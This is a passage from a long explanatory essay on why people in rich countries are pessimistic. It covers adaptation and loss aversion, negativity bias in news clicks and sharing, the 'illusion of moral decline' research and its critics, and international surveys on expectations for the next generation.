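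Most of these agents were closer to ambitious than pessimistic, since their dissatisfaction sent them looking for something better. But in a larger grid where food was hard to reach, agents with an unchecked aspiration level came to value their surroundings so little that some took a needlessly long route to food right beside them. This resembles pessimism, but it developed where rewards were scarce, and agents avoided it when they also compared rewards with their expectations.

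### Whether growth makes countries happier

If reference points kept up fully with incomes, economic growth would not make a country any happier. The economist Richard Easterlin reported a similar pattern in 1974. Richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but Americans as a whole had not become happier as the United States grew richer.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008, using data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied and that satisfaction generally rose as economies grew. On their account, each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. At 2 per cent growth a year, income takes 35 years to double, so the benefit is easy to miss in a short series of surveys. Easterlin and colleagues replied that satisfaction follows income through booms and recessions but not over periods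 of ten years or more.

Even Stevenson and Wolfers accepted that the United States did not fit their pattern. Brookings' *The paradox of unhappy growth* (2026) describes a decades-long decline in American well-being despite strong growth, and examines whether the country is an outlier. If people fully adapted to gains, well-being would stay flat, so a decline must have some other cause.

Comparison with other people could also explain why life satisfaction stays flat as incomes grow, because growth cannot raise everyone's income rank. The Wellbeing Research Centre reports in *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide but social capital can buffer its effects* that a study of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries linked life satisfaction to income rank. The link was weaker where civic and community life was strong.

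### How much more a loss counts

Losses might explain what adaptation cannot. Ridley suggests that loss aversion kept our ancestors safe, and popular books often say that losses feel twice as powerful as gains. The figure comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In their 1992 version, the value of a change x from the reference point is

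v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss.

The exponent α is less than 1, so the second £100 matters less than the first. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. When λ is 1, gains and losses of the same size count equally, and when it is above 1, losses count for more.

Kahneman and Tversky estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students. With those figures, winning £100 has a value of about 58 and losing £100 a value of about −129. Someone who gives equal weight to both outcomes of a coin toss would risk £100 on it only if they could win more than about £251.

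Later estimates of λ vary. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, Alexander Brown and colleagues found an average of about 1.96. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues found only 1.31 in a smaller meta-analysis of risky bets, which would reduce the £251 to about £136. Walasek and Neil Stewart had earlier shown that λ depends on the bets people see. When the possible losses covered a wider range than the possible gains, loss aversion disappeared or reversed, much as one would expect from range-frequency theory.

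In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that much of the evidence for loss aversion shows only a preference for leaving things as they are. In a typical experiment, people who own a mug demand more to sell it than others will pay to buy one. But people also tend to refuse to swap a coin for another of the same value, which loss aversion explains poorly because they have little to lose. Gal and Rucker concluded that losses sometimes count more than gains, sometimes less and sometimes the same.

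Kellen Mrkva and colleagues responded in 2020 with data from five samples totalling 17,720 people. Most people were loss averse, although those who knew more about what they were choosing were less loss averse. Loss aversion is therefore common in choices about money, and on average people weigh losses somewhere between slightly more and twice as heavily as equal gains.

Researchers usually calculate λ from people's choices, and people may overestimate how much a loss will hurt, so even a λ of 2 would not mean that losses *feel* twice as bad. The surveys of British and German incomes are better evidence about well-being.

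### How affluence leaves more to lose

Adaptation and loss aversion have a stronger effect together than either does alone. Suppose a woman's income rises from £30,000 to £50,000, and she gets used to it, so that £50,000 becomes her reference point. If her income then falls to £40,000, she feels a loss of £10,000, although she still earns £10,000 more than when she started. With a λ of 2, and leaving out the exponent, that loss counts as much as the earlier gain of £20,000. A fall back to £30,000 would count twice as much as the gain, even though she once found that income normal.

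A person can feel a loss while getting richer. In Rayo and Becker's model, the reference point is what a person can expect to achieve, and after years of growth, people may expect more growth. A worker on £50,000 who expects a rise of £1,500 and gets £500 is £1,000 short of her reference point. If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (a λ of 2), that shortfall feels as bad to her as an unexpected £2,000 would feel good. A slowdown could therefore cause widespread disappointment in a country where nearly everyone's income was still rising.

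Loss aversion could also make people resist changes that would enrich them on average. Suppose a new technology will bring half of a country's workers £150 each and cost the other half £100 each, and nobody knows who will gain. The average worker gains £25. Someone with a λ of 2 will oppose the technology, because a loss of £100 weighs as much as a gain of £200. Someone with a λ of 1.31 will support it. Whether loss aversion makes people resist such changes therefore depends partly on its size, which is disputed.

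This argument has limits. The affluent have savings, insurance and skills that make a serious fall less likely and easier to bear. People also adapt to many losses, so a smaller house may come to feel normal just as the larger one did. Most importantly, loss aversion concerns how much a loss matters to someone, not how probable they think it is, so on its own it can make people cautious but not pessimistic.

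### The fear of slipping down the ladder

*Expecting to lose economic standing hurts well-being more than expecting to gain* (Setionago, 2026) describes four studies in Spain and the United States led by Davide Melita, a psychologist at the University of Granada. The researchers measured status anxiety, which is worry about one's place in the social and economic hierarchy. People who expected to move down had more status anxiety, and people with more status anxiety were less satisfied with their lives. Expecting to move up had weaker and less consistent effects.

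Loss aversion would predict this asymmetry but may not be its cause. The fall some people expect may be larger than the rise others expect, and dissatisfied people may be more likely to expect a fall. Some of these expectations may also be accurate. Setionago notes that some people in wealthy countries expect lower living standards than earlier generations had, which could be a reasonable forecast for a young person facing high rents.

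Inequality can affect status anxiety in opposing ways. For *Does income inequality increase status anxiety?*, Melita, Rodríguez-Bailón and Willis (2023) ran two experiments with 1,117 people. In the second, people who saw more inequality expected less movement up or down. Less hope of rising tended to increase their anxiety, while less fear of falling tended to reduce it.

Beliefs about opportunity may make an actual loss of status less painful. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology followed more than 6,500 people for between three months and two years. Losing status reduced life satisfaction less among those who believed they could improve their position later. Studies of people who actually moved up or down are less consistent than the studies of expectations. Hadjar, Kratz and Samuel (2024) describe their results as mixed and dependent on country and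 culture.

### Feeling no better off and feeling threatened

A man who has fully adapted to central heating may say in a survey that life is much the same as before, but adaptation gives him no reason to say that it will get worse. He would feel threatened only if he also believed he might lose the heating, perhaps because he had read about gas shortages. Loss aversion would then make that prospect upset him more than the heating ever pleased him.

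Researchers could tell these two states apart by asking people how satisfied they are and what they expect to happen. If adaptation were the only cause, satisfaction would stay level as a country grew richer, and people would be neither hopeful nor gloomy about the future. If fear of loss were a cause, the most pessimistic people would be those who thought their own position was insecure, whatever their current income.

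Fear of personal loss also doesn't explain why people are more pessimistic about society than about their own lives. Someone who feels secure herself could still fear a national loss, but her reference point would then be her idea of how the country used to be, which she would have to get from memory or from other people.

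## How news and memory make the present look bad

Most people cannot see for themselves whether a whole country is declining, so they compare what they learn, mostly from news and conversation, with what they remember.

### The demand for bad news

Kotler and Diamandis argue that the media have learned to profit from people's appetite for bad news. The broadest evidence on how people react to news comes from an experiment that Soroka, Fournier and Nir reported in 2019 in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*. They showed real video news stories to people in 17 countries on six continents.

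The Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that, on average, viewers sweated more during negative stories and the time between their heartbeats varied more. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and it varied widely from person to person. The researchers concluded that positive news has a large audience too.

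Warren, who covered the work for the British Psychological Society, notes that these recordings are only one way to measure engagement. A story can make someone sweat without making them want to see another. FORRT, an online record of replications, lists one by Dubèl and colleagues (2024). They planned their analysis in advance and found "suggestive evidence" that negative news makes people sweat more.

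Clicks are better evidence of what people choose. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used records from Upworthy, a website that presented itself as a positive news outlet. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random to see which got the most clicks. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of these tests.

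On average, 1.39 per cent of views led to a click. In a headline of typical length, about 15 words, each negative word raised that rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. These changes are relative, so one negative word would take a typical headline from 139 clicks per 10,000 views to about 142. Other differences between headlines could matter far more. Four headlines for the same story about cannabis had click rates from 0.58 to 0.94 per cent.

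The tests compared headlines for the same story, so they show a mild preference for negative wording but not whether people prefer stories about bad events. The preference was strongest for news about government and the economy, the kind most likely to affect opinions of the country.

The effect also varied by emotion. Sad words raised clicks slightly, angry words made no clear difference, and fearful words slightly lowered them, although the researchers had predicted that fear would raise them. If people clicked because a headline made them sense a threat, fearful words should have raised clicks the most.

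In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) counted the Facebook and Twitter posts linking to 95,282 news articles from 2019 to 2021. The articles came from the websites of the Guardian and the Daily Mail in Britain and the New York Post and the New York Times in the United States. After allowing for other characteristics of the articles, they estimated that negative ones received 91 per cent more posts overall, with 98 per cent more on Facebook and 34 per cent more on Twitter.

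This was not an experiment, so negative articles may have spread partly because they covered bigger events. Watson and colleagues also describe earlier studies with mixed results. In a Dutch sample, positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did, and positive New York Times articles were more likely to reach the paper's "most emailed" list. In the 2024 study, negativity was more strongly linked to sharing when an article was about politicians on the opposite side from the news site, which looks more like hostility to rivals than vigilance against danger.

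People also pass news on by retelling it. In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (Little and Dunstone, 2025) reviews one such experiment, in which people recalled more from stories about bad events than from stories about good ones. Events that were ambiguous at the start of a chain became negative in the retelling.

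In another experiment they describe, people remembered information about survival well, but remembered negative information and information about relationships better. This result, like the one for fearful headlines, fits poorly with the idea that people want bad news because it warns them of danger.

### What the advocates' figures measure

Kotler and Diamandis write that social media users are "twice as likely to click" on negative news as on positive news, and credit a recent study from Cambridge. The description fits the study by Watson and colleagues, most of whom work there, but they measured sharing rather than clicking. One of them, David Stillwell, says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* that they already knew people were more likely to read negative news and "wanted to find out something different".

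Sharing an article is public, unlike reading it, and people often share to show which side they are on. They also share only a fraction of what they read. A near-doubling of shares is therefore poor evidence that people are twice as keen to read bad news.

Kotler and Diamandis also say that Upworthy's click rate rose "two to three percent" for every negative word. That is correct as a relative increase, which amounts to about three extra clicks per 10,000 views, but a reader could easily take it to mean two or three per 100.

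Their claim that people pay "10 times more attention" to bad news than to good appears to have no published source, and none of the effects above is nearly that large. It may have come from an interview with Big Think, in which Diamandis said that 90 per cent of news is negative because that is what people pay attention to. Nine bad stories for every good one is nearly ten to one, but that ratio describes what outlets publish rather than how much attention people give it.

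The figure of 90 per cent may be too high even for the news. Stanford HAI's *The data behind your doom scroll* describes an analysis of social media in which news sources posted almost twice as much negative content as positive.

### What editors choose and what they can't report

Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, even though positive words reduced clicks, so editors don't simply supply whatever gets the most clicks.

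Competition may push editors towards bad news. In an analysis described by Stanford HAI, the most politically biased outlets posted about 12 per cent more negative, emotionally stirring content than balanced outlets, and such posts were the most likely to go viral. The balanced outlets then posted more of this content over time. Brian Knutson, one of the researchers, thinks they were following their biased rivals to gain engagement. An inherited taste for bad news can't by itself explain why what outlets posted changed within a few years.

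News would lean towards the bad even if neither editors nor readers had any bias because, as *The seven laws of declinism* notes, progress tends to be gradual while setbacks happen all at once. Gapminder's *The Negativity Instinct* adds that people often don't hear when things are getting better.

Suppose a country's road deaths fall steadily from ten a day to five over ten years. This saves thousands of lives, but an editor who reports only what happened yesterday will cover the crashes and miss the decline, because the improvement on any single day is too small to report.

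The number of crashes to report would still halve, and attentive readers might notice. But editors will fill a ten-story bulletin however safe the country becomes, using milder events or events from further away if necessary. This resembles the widening idea of threat, except that the editors' standards change and readers may not know it.

### Why memory has to be kind to the past

Constant bad news can give people a low opinion of the present, but it doesn't explain why they think the past was better, since the news was bad then too. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, suggest that biased memory explains this. They cite evidence that people are more likely to forget bad events than good ones, and more likely to misremember bad events as good than the reverse. The emotion attached to bad memories also fades faster than the emotion attached to good ones, which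 psychologists call the fading affect bias. An insult that ruined a week may seem funny ten years later, while a kindness from the same week still gives some pleasure.

Mastroianni and Gilbert combine this with biased exposure, the tendency to hear more bad than good about strangers. Suppose a woman hears of 20 cruel acts and 10 kind ones every year, and the world never changes. Each memory starts with a strength of 1. Every year, memories of kind acts lose 5 per cent of their strength and memories of cruel acts lose 15 per cent. Her impression of a year is the total strength of its good memories minus that of its bad ones.

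This year scores 10 − 20 = −10. The year a decade ago scores

10 × 0.95¹⁰ − 20 × 0.85¹⁰ = 5.99 − 3.94,

or about +2. She concludes that people used to be kind and have become cruel.

The table shows what happens if we change her exposure or her memory. In the last row, she hears about 20 kind acts and 10 cruel ones.

| What she hears and how she remembers it | This year | 10 years ago | 20 years ago |
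|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad, and bad memories fade faster | −10 | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| Mostly bad, and all memories fade at the slower rate | −10 | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| Mostly bad, and good memories fade faster | −10 | −10.0 | −6.8 |
| Mostly good, and bad memories fade faster | +10 | +10.0 | +6.8 |

If all of a person's memories fade equally, the past looks less bad to her than the present, but never good. If her good memories fade faster than her bad ones, she sees no decline over the past ten years.

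That third case is closest to what Kotler and Diamandis describe, because they say that negative things are more likely to stick in memory. If this were true over decades, people would see *less* decline, because the illusion depends on bad experiences losing their force. A general negativity bias that affected memory as well as attention would therefore work against the illusion.

Bad news may still be easier to remember in the short term. Longpré, Sauvageau and colleagues (2021), in *Staying informed without a cost*, describe an earlier experiment by their group in which women, but not men, recalled negative news better than neutral news a day later. In the 2021 study, 62 young adults recalled positive news no better than neutral news. Neither result conflicts with the fading affect bias, since people can remember a story vividly the next day and be less upset by it ten years later.

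### The illusion of moral decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert searched survey archives for questions about whether other people's morality had changed, and found 177 that had been put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of these questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. The figure was 86 per cent for 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

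People probably did not say this out of general gloom, because they also recognised some improvements. For instance, 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had got better.

Americans surveyed for the same paper also rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in various years. Older people saw more decline over their lifetimes, but only because they had lived longer; they saw the same decline per year as younger people. Findings on ambiguous faces and on concept change both suggested that older people should be less pessimistic, but these ratings show no sign of that.

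Mastroianni and Gilbert checked whether morality had really fallen by using surveys that asked about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before. If morality had been falling, the answers should have got worse over the years. About 4.5 million Americans answered 107 such questions, each repeated at least ten years apart, and their answers showed almost no change. Surveys of another 7.4 million people in other countries gave a similar result. Only about 575,000 people in the archived surveys, out of the study's 12.5 million respondents, said whether morality had changed.

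Laboratory games measure behaviour more directly. Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) describes other researchers' analysis of 511 experiments on cooperation. The researchers expected to find a decline, but cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017, as Mastroianni recounts in the newsletter Experimental History. When he and Gilbert paid people for accurate estimates of the change, participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points.

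Their explanation predicts that people will see less decline, or even improvement, among those they know, because most of what they hear about those people is good. It also predicts that people will see no decline before they were born, because they have no memories of that time.

In a test of the first prediction, 283 people compared 2005 with 2020. On a seven-point scale, they rated people in general 0.36 points worse in 2020, but rated the individuals they had known throughout those years 0.23 points better. They rated the younger people who had come into their lives below the older ones who had left, although this gap was smaller than the one for people in general.

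This is one of the few mechanisms that directly predict the gap between personal and societal pessimism, because people learn about their friends from experience and about strangers from the news. But the result could have other causes. People tend to drop friends who treat them badly, so those they have kept for 15 years may be kinder than average, and some may have grown kinder with age.

For the second prediction, 387 people rated five points in time.

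| Time | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the person's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Age 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

As predicted, people saw no decline before they were born. But they rated those years well above the middle of the scale, and they rated the year of their birth above the year they turned 20. They can't remember their birth or the years before it, so their favourable view of that time must come from something other than memory, perhaps from stories or from a positivity offset towards times they know little about.

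Mastroianni and Gilbert say that these tests make their mechanism "a viable candidate" but don't show that it caused the illusion. Neither test changed what people heard or remembered.

### Whether morality has really held steady

The writer Scott Alexander doubts that the surveys can show morality has stayed the same. In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline*, he points out that most questions about the present cover roughly 2000 to 2015, which may be too short a period to show a slow decline. Only one American series goes back to the 1960s. In it, people say whether they would be afraid to walk alone at night near their home. Their answers have barely changed, although the violent crime rate is about 2.5 times what it was then. Some people may feel just as safe because they moved to the suburbs.

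Alexander also found a series in which the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over some 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert counted this as negligible because the year of the survey explained only 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers. Alexander suspected that this statistic makes large changes look small, but wasn't sure.

He was right. If trust falls in a straight line from 45 to 30 per cent, the variance due to the year is 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that averages 37.5 per cent is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234, so the year accounts for about 0.8 per cent of the total. That share is small because people disagree so much in any one year, and it is compatible with a 15-point fall.

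This weakens the claim that nothing has changed, but it doesn't show that people now behave worse. Trust is an opinion about other people, and years of bad news could lower it even if their behaviour stayed the same. The experiments on cooperation avoid that problem, although a laboratory game is a narrow test of everyday kindness.

Alexander's deeper objection is that people may be judging the present by the standards they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. By those standards, America really has declined, but none of the questions about present morality covered sex, marriage, religion or patriotism. Judging by childhood standards could also explain why people think the decline began around the time they were born.

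*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people judged newer technologies and social changes to be more corrupting than older ones, with a correlation of 0.67. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth* suggests a different distortion, in which people assume that the children they grew up with were like they themselves are now. Well-read adults, for example, think children used to read more, while narcissistic adults think children used to be more narcissistic, which makes today's children seem less so.

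In Experimental History, Mastroianni argues that the results don't depend on the word "morality". People give similar answers about kindness, honesty and respect, and when pollsters ask for examples of moral decline, people often mention disrespect and lying. Alexander is more sympathetic to these narrower claims, though he suspects the meanings of "honest" and "kind" may have changed too.

The best reply to him is the paid estimates of cooperation. People were estimating what players did in a particular game, so a change in moral standards can't explain why they got it wrong.

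### Whether the belief has grown

Anderson (2025), in *Replication of “The Illusion of Moral Decline” by Mastroianni & Gilbert*, repeated part of the work by asking 86 Americans to rate people today, when the respondent was about 20, and when the respondent was born. They rated people today 1.08 points below those in their birth year, compared with 0.92 points in the original study. The drop between birth and age 20 was also similar in size to the original, but was not statistically significant in this small sample. The replication supports the claim that people perceive a decline, but doesn't test why.

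Whether the perception of moral decline has stayed constant is less certain. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that Americans were about as likely to report moral decline in 2019 as in 1949. But Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse* (2026) objects that the 177 items in their study include more than 70 different questions, and that their model does not account for which question people answered. If pollsters in later years used questions that were less likely to draw reports of decline, growing pessimism would not show up in the results.

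The blog's author looked at two frequently asked poll questions. Satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics clearly fell. Answers about whether moral values were getting better or worse had no clear trend, though they may have become more negative after 2004. The margin of error on Mastroianni and Gilbert's own estimate also allows for a rise in the share reporting decline of up to 0.24 percentage points a year, or about 17 points over 70 years.

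If the belief has been constant since 1949, neither social media nor recent prosperity can have created it. If it has grown, biased memory can't be the whole explanation unless people now hear more bad news or forget it faster.

Similar illusions may exist outside morality, as Mastroianni suspects for democracy, culture and art, but each subject needs its own test. In *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality* (2026), people thought the gap between rich and poor was widening over time, but the perceived difference between the present and only five years earlier was not statistically significant. Inequality can also really grow, so believing that it has isn't necessarily an illusion.

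## Does the account explain pessimism in rich countries?

Many people in both rich and poorer countries are pessimistic about the future, though people in a few rich countries are generally hopeful. In late 2025, the communications firm Edelman (2026) surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries. On average, 32 per cent expected the next generation to be better off. The share was 6 per cent in France, 8 in Germany, 16 in Canada and 21 in the United States. Rediff's *53% Indians Foresee Better Tomorrows* (2026) gives the highest share as 65 per cent, in both Saudi Arabia and Nigeria.

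### What the surveys ask

For *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), Edelman asked how "the state of things in your country" will be for the next generation compared with today. People can take that phrase to mean anything from wages to manners. Edelman reports the share who chose one of the two "better" answers out of five. In France that share was 6 per cent, but the other 94 per cent include people who expect no change.

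The Pew Research Center asks a narrower question, whether children in the respondent's country will grow up to be better or worse off financially than their parents. Its *Optimism about the future of the economy and views about political reform* gives the results for spring 2024. In India, 75 per cent said better off, as did 71 per cent in Indonesia. But only 34 per cent did in Kenya and 27 per cent in South Africa, much the same as in Germany and the United States.

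For its *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), the polling firm Ipsos asked 23,642 people in 30 countries whether 2025 had been a bad year for their country, and whether it had been a bad year for them and their family. The table gives percentages for six countries.

| Country | Next generation better off (Edelman) | Children financially better off (Pew) | Bad year for my country (Ipsos) | Bad year for me and my family (Ipsos) |
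|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 14 | 85 | 45 |
| Germany | 8 | 35 | 71 | 46 |
| Japan | 14 | 16 | 55 | 38 |
| Canada | 16 | 16 | 71 | 51 |
| United States | 21 | 26 | 68 | 52 |
| India | 53 | 75 | 62 | 62 |

Germany looks far more pessimistic in Edelman's survey than in Pew's. The results may be compatible, since a German could reasonably expect children to earn more but live in a country that works less well. The two surveys were also more than a year apart.

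The surveys also differ in how they sample people. Edelman and Ipsos question people online, while Pew Research Center's *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* describes nationally representative surveys of 41,503 adults outside the United States. In countries where many poorer people are offline, an online sample probably contains too many educated city-dwellers, so Edelman's figures for India or Nigeria may not reflect villagers' views well.

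Indians were more likely than Japanese people to say that 2025 had been a bad year, both for their country and for themselves, yet they were far more hopeful about the next generation. A general tendency to see the bad side of things would make people gloomy about both the past year and the future. Part of the difference may arise because the questions about the future ask whether life will *improve*, which is harder in a country where life is already comfortable.

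National wealth alone doesn't determine whether people are pessimistic, however. Pew Research Center's *Views of children's financial future* reports that about two-thirds of people in Turkey, Kenya and South Africa expected children to be worse off. Poland and Singapore, both high-income countries, had more optimists than pessimists. An Ipsos survey covered by Autocar Professional (2026) found that 82 per cent of Singaporeans thought their country was heading in the right direction, compared with an average of 41 per cent across 30 countries.

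### Content at home, gloomy about the country

People are usually more satisfied with their own lives than with their country. Gallup found in 2025 that 81 per cent of Americans were satisfied with their personal life, while 77 per cent were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats were satisfied with their personal life and 3 per cent with the country. *Understanding Collective Discontents* (2015) describes a similar gap in the Netherlands, where 82 per cent of people were happy with their personal life but about three-quarters thought society was moving in the wrong direction.

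The same split appears between people's views of their own finances and of the national economy. In a Federal Reserve survey of 13,099 Americans in October 2025, reported by Dan Burns of Reuters, 73 per cent said they were at least doing okay financially, but only 26 per cent rated the national economy as good or excellent, down from 50 per cent in 2019. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026) suggests that this gap could help explain why consumers have kept spending. If so, people base their spending on their own finances rather than on their opinion of the economy.

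The size of these gaps depends partly on wording, since "doing okay" is a lower standard than "good". Ipsos used the same wording for its country and personal questions and still found a gap. In its survey, 66 per cent called 2025 a bad year for their country, and 50 per cent called it a bad year for themselves and their family. The gap was 40 points in France and 34 in Britain, but India had no gap, and Singaporeans were slightly more likely to report a bad year for themselves (48 per cent) than for their country (45 per cent).

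Psychologists have also found this split in experiments. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, a set of studies with 691 people, Americans thought more readily of good events than bad ones in their own future, but more readily of bad events than good ones in their country's future. Canadians showed the same pattern. *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* found that British people also pictured national decline, but that this was only weakly related to how they pictured their own lives. If a generally gloomy temperament shaped both views, the relation should have been strong.

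Chinese people seem to differ in expecting their country's future to be about as good as their own. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) asked 226 students and 220 other adults to imagine specific events in either their own future or China's. Nobody was asked about both, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. For events 10 to 15 years away, students rated their own future 5.36 out of 7 and China's 5.67, while the other adults gave ratings of 5.74 and 5.79. The difference was not significant in either group.

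Earlier researchers had attributed such results to strong national identity, general satisfaction with the country and positive framing in Chinese news. Some people may also have been reluctant to write anything bad about China's future. The data come from 2020, so they can't show whether Chinese people have become gloomier since.

In some rich countries, people's confidence about their own lives is also limited. Ipsos found that only 41 per cent of people in France and 44 per cent in Japan expected 2026 to be a better year for them, compared with 90 per cent in Indonesia. Semafor's *Fewer Americans think they’ll live quality lives, poll finds* (2026) reports that fewer than six in ten US adults expected their lives in five years to be close to ideal, the lowest share in two decades of Gallup polling.

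### What a shared trait can explain

If all humans inherited the same bias towards danger, the bias can't by itself explain why 6 per cent of people in France are hopeful and 65 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It can't explain rapid change either. Between Edelman's last two surveys, the hopeful share fell by 13 points in both India and China and rose by 15 in Nigeria. It fell in 22 of the 28 countries and rose in five.

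Edelman asked only part of each national sample of 1,200 or more this question. If that part was half, changes of more than about 7 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But the fall in India may not reflect a general loss of confidence. In Ipsos surveys that overlapped with Edelman's, Indians were 9 points less likely than a year earlier to say that their country had had a bad year.

A shared bias could still amplify differences that something else creates. Suppose people in one country hear of four good developments and three bad ones, and people in another hear of four good and one bad. If everyone gives good and bad equal weight, the balance is +1 in the first country and +3 in the second. If everyone counts bad developments double, the balances become −2 and +2. The bias has doubled the difference between the countries and turned the first from hopeful to gloomy. We would still have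 to look at the economy, the politics or the media to explain why the first country's news was worse.

Biased exposure to news is the mechanism in this account most likely to interact with local conditions in this way, because media differ between countries and people rely on them more to judge how the nation is doing than to judge their own lives. *Why do Americans foresee a grim future for their country?* reports that reading negative news made Americans imagine a darker national future, largely by lowering their opinion of the country's current state. A moving reference point also depends on circumstances, such as how fast incomes have been growing.

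If people count milder problems as threats when serious dangers become rare, this should contribute most to pessimism in the safest countries. Japan is safe and pessimistic, which fits, but Singapore is also rich and very safe, and its people are hopeful.

Threat detection is the part of the account that fits the survey record least well, because fear of an enemy is evidently different from gloom about one's country. Smith, Cooperman and Deane (2026), in *On the Country’s 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood*, list the share of Americans satisfied with the way things were going in the country since 1991. In a survey that ended on 4 September 2001, it was 41 per cent. Two weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, it was 57 per cent. Few events in American history can have been more alarming, yet satisfaction rose, presumably because people felt united. In October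 2008, during the financial crisis, the share fell to 11 per cent, although the danger was far less visible.

Age makes less difference than some laboratory findings suggested. The youngest American adults are the most pessimistic about 2050, but in most of the 36 countries Pew surveyed, older and younger adults had similar expectations for children's finances.

### Growth, wages and houses

The simplest rival explanation is that people judge the future by how the economy has done recently. In 2014, only 28 per cent of people in advanced economies expected children to be better off. *America more pessimistic than poor nations* (CNNMoney, 2014) quotes the Pew researcher Katie Simmons, who said people were "responding to the growth they've experienced recently".

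In an older analysis by the Pew Research Center, optimism matched income growth in some countries but not in others. Income per person had grown by 266 per cent in India since 1990, and 66 per cent of Indians were hopeful for the next generation. In Brazil it had grown by only 36 per cent, and 53 per cent expected children to be worse off. But growth alone doesn't explain the difference between the Philippines and Tunisia, where incomes had grown by 90 and 93 per cent, yet 69 per cent of Filipinos were hopeful and 64 per cent of Tunisians were pessimistic.

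Wage growth matters because it protects people who end up in worse jobs than their parents had. Suppose a daughter's job pays 20 per cent less than her father's at any given time. If all wages grow by 2 per cent a year for 30 years, they rise by 81 per cent, and she still earns 45 per cent more than he did. If they grow by 0.5 per cent a year, they rise by only 16 per cent, and she earns 7 per cent less. Slower growth therefore makes it more likely that children really will be worse off than their parents, even though the country is richer.

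American wages have grown at about the slower of these rates. Draeger (2025), in *Americans Expect Children To Be Worse Off Financially Than Their Parents*, notes that median wages rose by 12.6 per cent after inflation between 2000 and 2025, while the economy grew by 71 per cent. Part of this gap reflects population growth of about a fifth, but output per person still rose roughly three times as much as the median wage.

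Houses have become harder to buy as well. Draeger reports that the average American home cost about four times the median household income between 1965 and 2000 and now costs about seven times. A household that sets aside a tenth of its income would need eight years to save a 20 per cent deposit at the old ratio and 14 at the new one, ignoring interest and further price rises. The average age of first-time buyers rose from 28 in 1991 to 40 in 2025.

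These figures make it easier to understand why, in the poll that Draeger cites, 51 per cent of Americans expected today's children to be worse off financially than their parents and only 14 per cent expected them to be better off. But they don't show that wages and house prices caused those answers. If money worries were the main cause, poorer people should be gloomier than richer ones, but Pew found few major differences by income. Well-off parents may worry about their children's rent, or people of all incomes may be basing their answers on the same news.

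Pessimism can also outlast a crisis. Brookings reports that the share of Americans satisfied with the opportunity to get ahead by working hard fell from 75 per cent before the 2008 financial crisis to 51 per cent after it. In 2026 it was 52 per cent. It may have stayed low because people are slow to learn that a danger has passed, or because opportunities never fully recovered.

### Inequality and competition

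In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people who saw the gap between rich and poor as a very big problem were especially pessimistic about children's finances. Inequality could cause pessimism by making it harder for ordinary families to share in growth. But people who are unhappy with their country may give the bleaker answer to both questions.

*The bright side of pessimism* describes three experiments, with people from Spain, Australia and the United States, in which researchers varied how unequal a fictional society was. When inequality was high, participants thought the society's members were more competitive, less cooperative and more focused on their own goals. The paper suggests that inequality therefore turns people's attention to themselves, which may make them unrealistically optimistic about their own lives. This could explain why people are pessimistic about society but optimistic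 about their own lives, since someone who sees society as competitive can still expect to do well in it.

Yong and colleagues give competition an evolutionary explanation. Their "social evolutionary mismatch and competition hypothesis" starts from the claim that people evolved in fairly equal bands of roughly 100 to 150, where they knew everyone they compared themselves with. Modern societies expose them to far more rivals, some of them real and some only apparent, and Yong and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

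- People treat the most successful members of a huge population as if they were local rivals.
- Cues of status that were once hard to fake, such as skill or generosity, have given way to ones that people can easily exaggerate, such as a carefully chosen photograph.
- Comparison used to come and go, but on social media it never stops.

What people do next depends on whether they think they can win and whether they feel free to drop out. Those who see no chance of winning and feel free to drop out may lower their ambitions, as in the Chinese "lying flat" movement. Those who can't drop out try harder. If they then fail, they blame themselves when they think the contest was fair and turn their anger on others when they think it was rigged.

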